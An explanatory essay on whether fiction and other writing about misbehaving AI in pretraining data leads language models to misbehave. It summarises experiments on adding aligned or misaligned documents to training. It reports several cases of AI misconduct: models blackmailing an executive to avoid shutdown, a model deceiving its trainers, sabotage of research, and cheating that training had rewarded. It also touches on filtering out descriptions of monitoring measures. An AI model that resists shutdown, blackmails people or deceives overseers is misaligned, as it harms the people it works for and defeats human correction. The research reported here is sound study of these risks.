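Novels about escaping AI can end up in the public text that companies use to pretrain language models. After pretraining, developers train the model to answer as a character, a helpful AI assistant. Some researchers worry that the model may draw the rest of that character from the AIs in its training text. If those AIs mostly lie, seize power or resist being switched off, the model may predict that an AI would do these things and, since it is playing an AI, do them itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It happens to the model in Gwern Branwen's story.

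Models can pick up habits from descriptions. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions a model that researchers trained on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and is made by a company called Latent AI. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic had a more worrying case with Claude 4. The company had published transcripts of experiments in which a model deceived its trainers, and Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of that deceptive AI during training, probably because the transcripts were in its training text. Those transcripts came from research, though, not from a novel.

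Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, told Transformer that it is still "pretty hypothetical", although he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He finds it suspicious that models misbehave in so many ways that people had already described online. But those people may have predicted the behaviour correctly, or researchers may find only what they look for. To show that the writing caused the behaviour, researchers would have to change a model's training text and keep everything else the same.

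### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made this comparison with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. Each model had 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text, then 50 billion more in a stage called midtraining, which uses longer and better documents. The four differed in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model got ordinary web text.
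- The filtered model got the same text without most of the documents about AI, which made up about 9 percent of it. Other documents from the collection filled the gap.
- A third model got the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces an important choice and takes the misaligned action.
- The fourth got a similar quantity of documents in which the AI takes the aligned action, often after considering the other one.

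The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Another AI model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether a lesson carries over to new situations.

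The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It also includes a fifth model, which was trained on the misaligned documents only during midtraining.

| What the model read | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched, after later training | Held-out, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
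| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Before further training, the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one on both sets of questions, which fits the hypothesis. Adding good examples helped far more than removing text. Adding bad examples throughout made only a small difference on the matched questions and none on the others.

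A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to chance. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position on the page. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this tendency pulls the score towards 50 percent and may explain some of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The team could also afford only one run of each model, at about $35,000 a run, so some of the gap could be luck. The fifth model's 67 percent is too far from 50 to explain in this way, so a small model can evidently learn from documents that an AI is supposed to choose badly.

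### The model that should have been worst

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same later training, first with about two million sample conversations and then with pairs of better and worse answers. The model that had read the good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, on 13 percent of the matched questions against 35 percent. When both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9 and 34 percent.

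The model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AIs ended at 27 percent, below the unfiltered model and even the filtered one. This result is evidence against the idea that stories about bad machines simply teach a model to be bad, since that model should then have finished last. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily learn to avoid a bad behaviour if it has a clear concept of it, much as models trained on toxic language can learn not to produce it.

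That can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth model was also trained on a lot of text about bad behaviour, though later in training, and it finished well above the unfiltered one. The timing clearly matters, but nobody has a good explanation of why. In the model trained on bad examples throughout, the rate of bad choices even fell sharply early in midtraining, while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same.

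Existing science fiction is scattered through a model's pretraining text, so it is more like the examples added throughout, which left the finished model slightly better behaved, than the examples concentrated late in training, which made it behave worse. The comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that a few old novels have corrupted the models.

### Fiction was only part of the text

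The filter removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, or Skynet from the *Terminator* films. It also removed any document that mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic, MIRI or large language models, and most documents that contained both a word like "robot" and one like "dangerous". Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" triggered it most often. The removed documents included a news report about a public discussion at Carnegie Mellon University on the ethics of military AI. The fall from 45 to 31 percent therefore shows the effect of removing nearly everything about AI, including work on making it safe.

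The artificial documents were also mixed. Some were science fiction passages and film plots, and others were written as research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters.

In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report separate tests of long fiction, using only positive stories. One set consisted of 5,219 public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The other consisted of 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented symbol. Both worked much less well than the short documents. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, whereas the documents were only about an AI making a choice. The documents also closely resembled the test questions, which may explain much of their success.

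Nobody seems to have compared a model pretrained on a collection that includes science fiction to one pretrained on the same collection with only the science fiction removed.

### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

Anthropic came to this question through a 2025 test that put models from several companies, including its own, into invented dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, retold in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an AI monitoring the e-mail of a company called Summit Bridge learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, the figure for Claude Opus 4.

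In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour or in other skills might have accidentally rewarded it, or the safety training might have had gaps. They now think that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. When a test gave it an inbox and the ability to send messages, little of that training applied, and it relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

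The evidence that stories about escaping AI change the systems trained on them is fairly good. Better safety examples reduced the misbehaviour, and so did changing only the documents the model was trained on. Further training by reward did not bring the misbehaviour back, as it should have if Anthropic's rewards had caused it.

Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that the model treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in such a story would. To support this, they point to a test in which the AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a different, randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still high under its own name. The result fits the idea that the model had departed from its safety-trained character. But training that merely tied good behaviour to the word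 "Claude" would produce the same result, whatever the model had read about other AIs.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of stories more directly. They had a model write fiction about AIs that behave in accordance with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests. The researchers trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of these stories, about the length of 80 of the rewritten novels. They then trained it on some ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that was not trained on the stories.

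A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In another experiment, the researchers added 12,000 stories about AIs with good "mental health", meaning they can take criticism, set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. These stories cut the remaining misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

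Other methods worked at least as well without fiction. The most efficient used conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as training on about 28 times as many tokens of situations like those in the tests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced the same kind of misbehaviour by training on documents that discuss the specification a model is supposed to follow. Like the stories, these methods give reasons for good behaviour. Examples in which an AI declined to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also included its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent.

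### How the novelists got the blame

The headlines gave a simpler explanation. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) was typical, and IFLScience blamed "science fiction writers". Anthropic itself had blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction.

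But this was a guess about the cause, and the experiments tested a remedy. Stories about good AIs could improve a model even if its bad behaviour came from crime novels, office e-mails or news reports about real blackmailers. As Silicon Canals pointed out, Anthropic did not isolate science fiction novels as the cause. Anthropic's main finding was that its own safety training had failed to remove a bad habit the model picked up in pretraining.

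### How strong is the effect?

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a larger and more capable model, the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

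On the original questions, the copies came out in the expected order, though with smaller gaps between them. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents usually did equally well, and either kind was at least as good as none. The good documents did clearly better in a blackmail test, but the bad ones did better in a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models worked as agents, they showed no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly make misalignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaves. This would also help explain why a model trained on many bad examples could end up better than one trained without them.

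Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked at how easily later training can undo such effects. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter that puts fair rules above profit when sending out trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the profitable one. When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the process but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favour profit. This model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed it in conversation.

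Good stories therefore offer little protection if a company's later training rewards something else. OpenAI blamed the break-out of July 2026 partly on training that had rewarded elaborate cheating, and uplifting novels would probably not have outweighed that. Later training may override bad stories just as easily. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes this case on behalf of the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Critics had told the group to stop describing disasters in case a model learned from them. The group accepts that this can happen, but thinks it usually requires text that is extremely prominent in the training, followed by little or no attempt to correct the behaviour. It cites an experiment in which a model picked up a tendency to cheat from documents, and every kind of later training that dealt with behaviour sharply reduced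 that tendency.

The weak point in this reply is that Claude 4 had plenty of later training, which worked in conversations but failed when the model had access to an inbox. So the effect of the stories depends on how well later training covers the situations a model will meet, which developers can't list in advance. The gap could widen as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports researcher Evan Hubinger's warning that the problem may become far worse once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because writing about them is much darker.

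A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article rejected the idea that these stories change AI systems. The writer argued that machines in novels and real machines misbehave for the same reason: power and survival are useful for almost any goal. If so, a model could reach that conclusion without being trained on novels, as Marvin Minsky's chess-playing robot does. This is a good argument against relying on filtering such stories out of training data. It doesn't show that training text has no effect, since the experiments changed models' behavior by changing only that text.

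### Writers or developers?

A single novel makes almost no difference to the training text. The rewritten novels average about 169,000 tokens each, or about one part in 90 million of the text Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. Moonshot would need more than 900,000 novels of that length to match the 1 percent of bad examples in the Tice experiment. A famous story counts for more than its length suggests, because reviews, jokes and news articles repeat it. But its author can't withdraw those, and a novelist who stopped writing about dangerous machines would lose readers without noticeably changing any model.

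Developers choose the training text, so the job is mostly theirs. Transformer describes three options: filter out stories about villainous AIs, label them as bad examples so that the model learns to tell the difference, or add stories about good AIs. Filtering looks like the least attractive general remedy. It did less than adding good examples in the Tice experiment, and a filter broad enough to catch most of the villains also removes a lot of useful knowledge. A narrow filter that removes descriptions of the security measures developers use to monitor their models has a better case. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that a model that hadn't been trained on these descriptions would have to work out for itself how to evade the measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it.

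Filtering out stories about villainous AIs might also miss stories about people that affect a model's behavior. In an experiment described in *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 very short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. In a related experiment with another model, the researchers gave helpful characters one odd habit and dismissive characters a different one. The model picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 percent of the time.

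These experiments did not test pretraining, but if the same thing happens there, a model would learn most from the characters most like an assistant. Colossus threatens cities, so it is not much like an assistant. Leinster's Joe is friendlier but may be a worse influence, because it politely helps anyone who asks, including people who want to poison someone.

People are already producing stories about well-behaved AIs in bulk. The novels with kindly AIs came from a project called Hyperstition, and Silverbook says in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that a $5,000 grant went towards generating about a billion tokens of text. The project's second report, *Special Persona Training*, tentatively finds that stories about angelic beings work less well than dense, repetitive statements that such beings are always good. *Machining Friction*, an essay on the project, expects such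 fiction to be schematic and "mind-numbingly dull", though nobody intends people to read it.

AI models write most of these stories, which creates another risk. A reader in a Hacker News discussion of *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results* quoted Branwen as finding that a large fraction of the entries could be read as allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless AIs are and why people should give them more autonomy. Branwen added that most of the judges had not noticed this.
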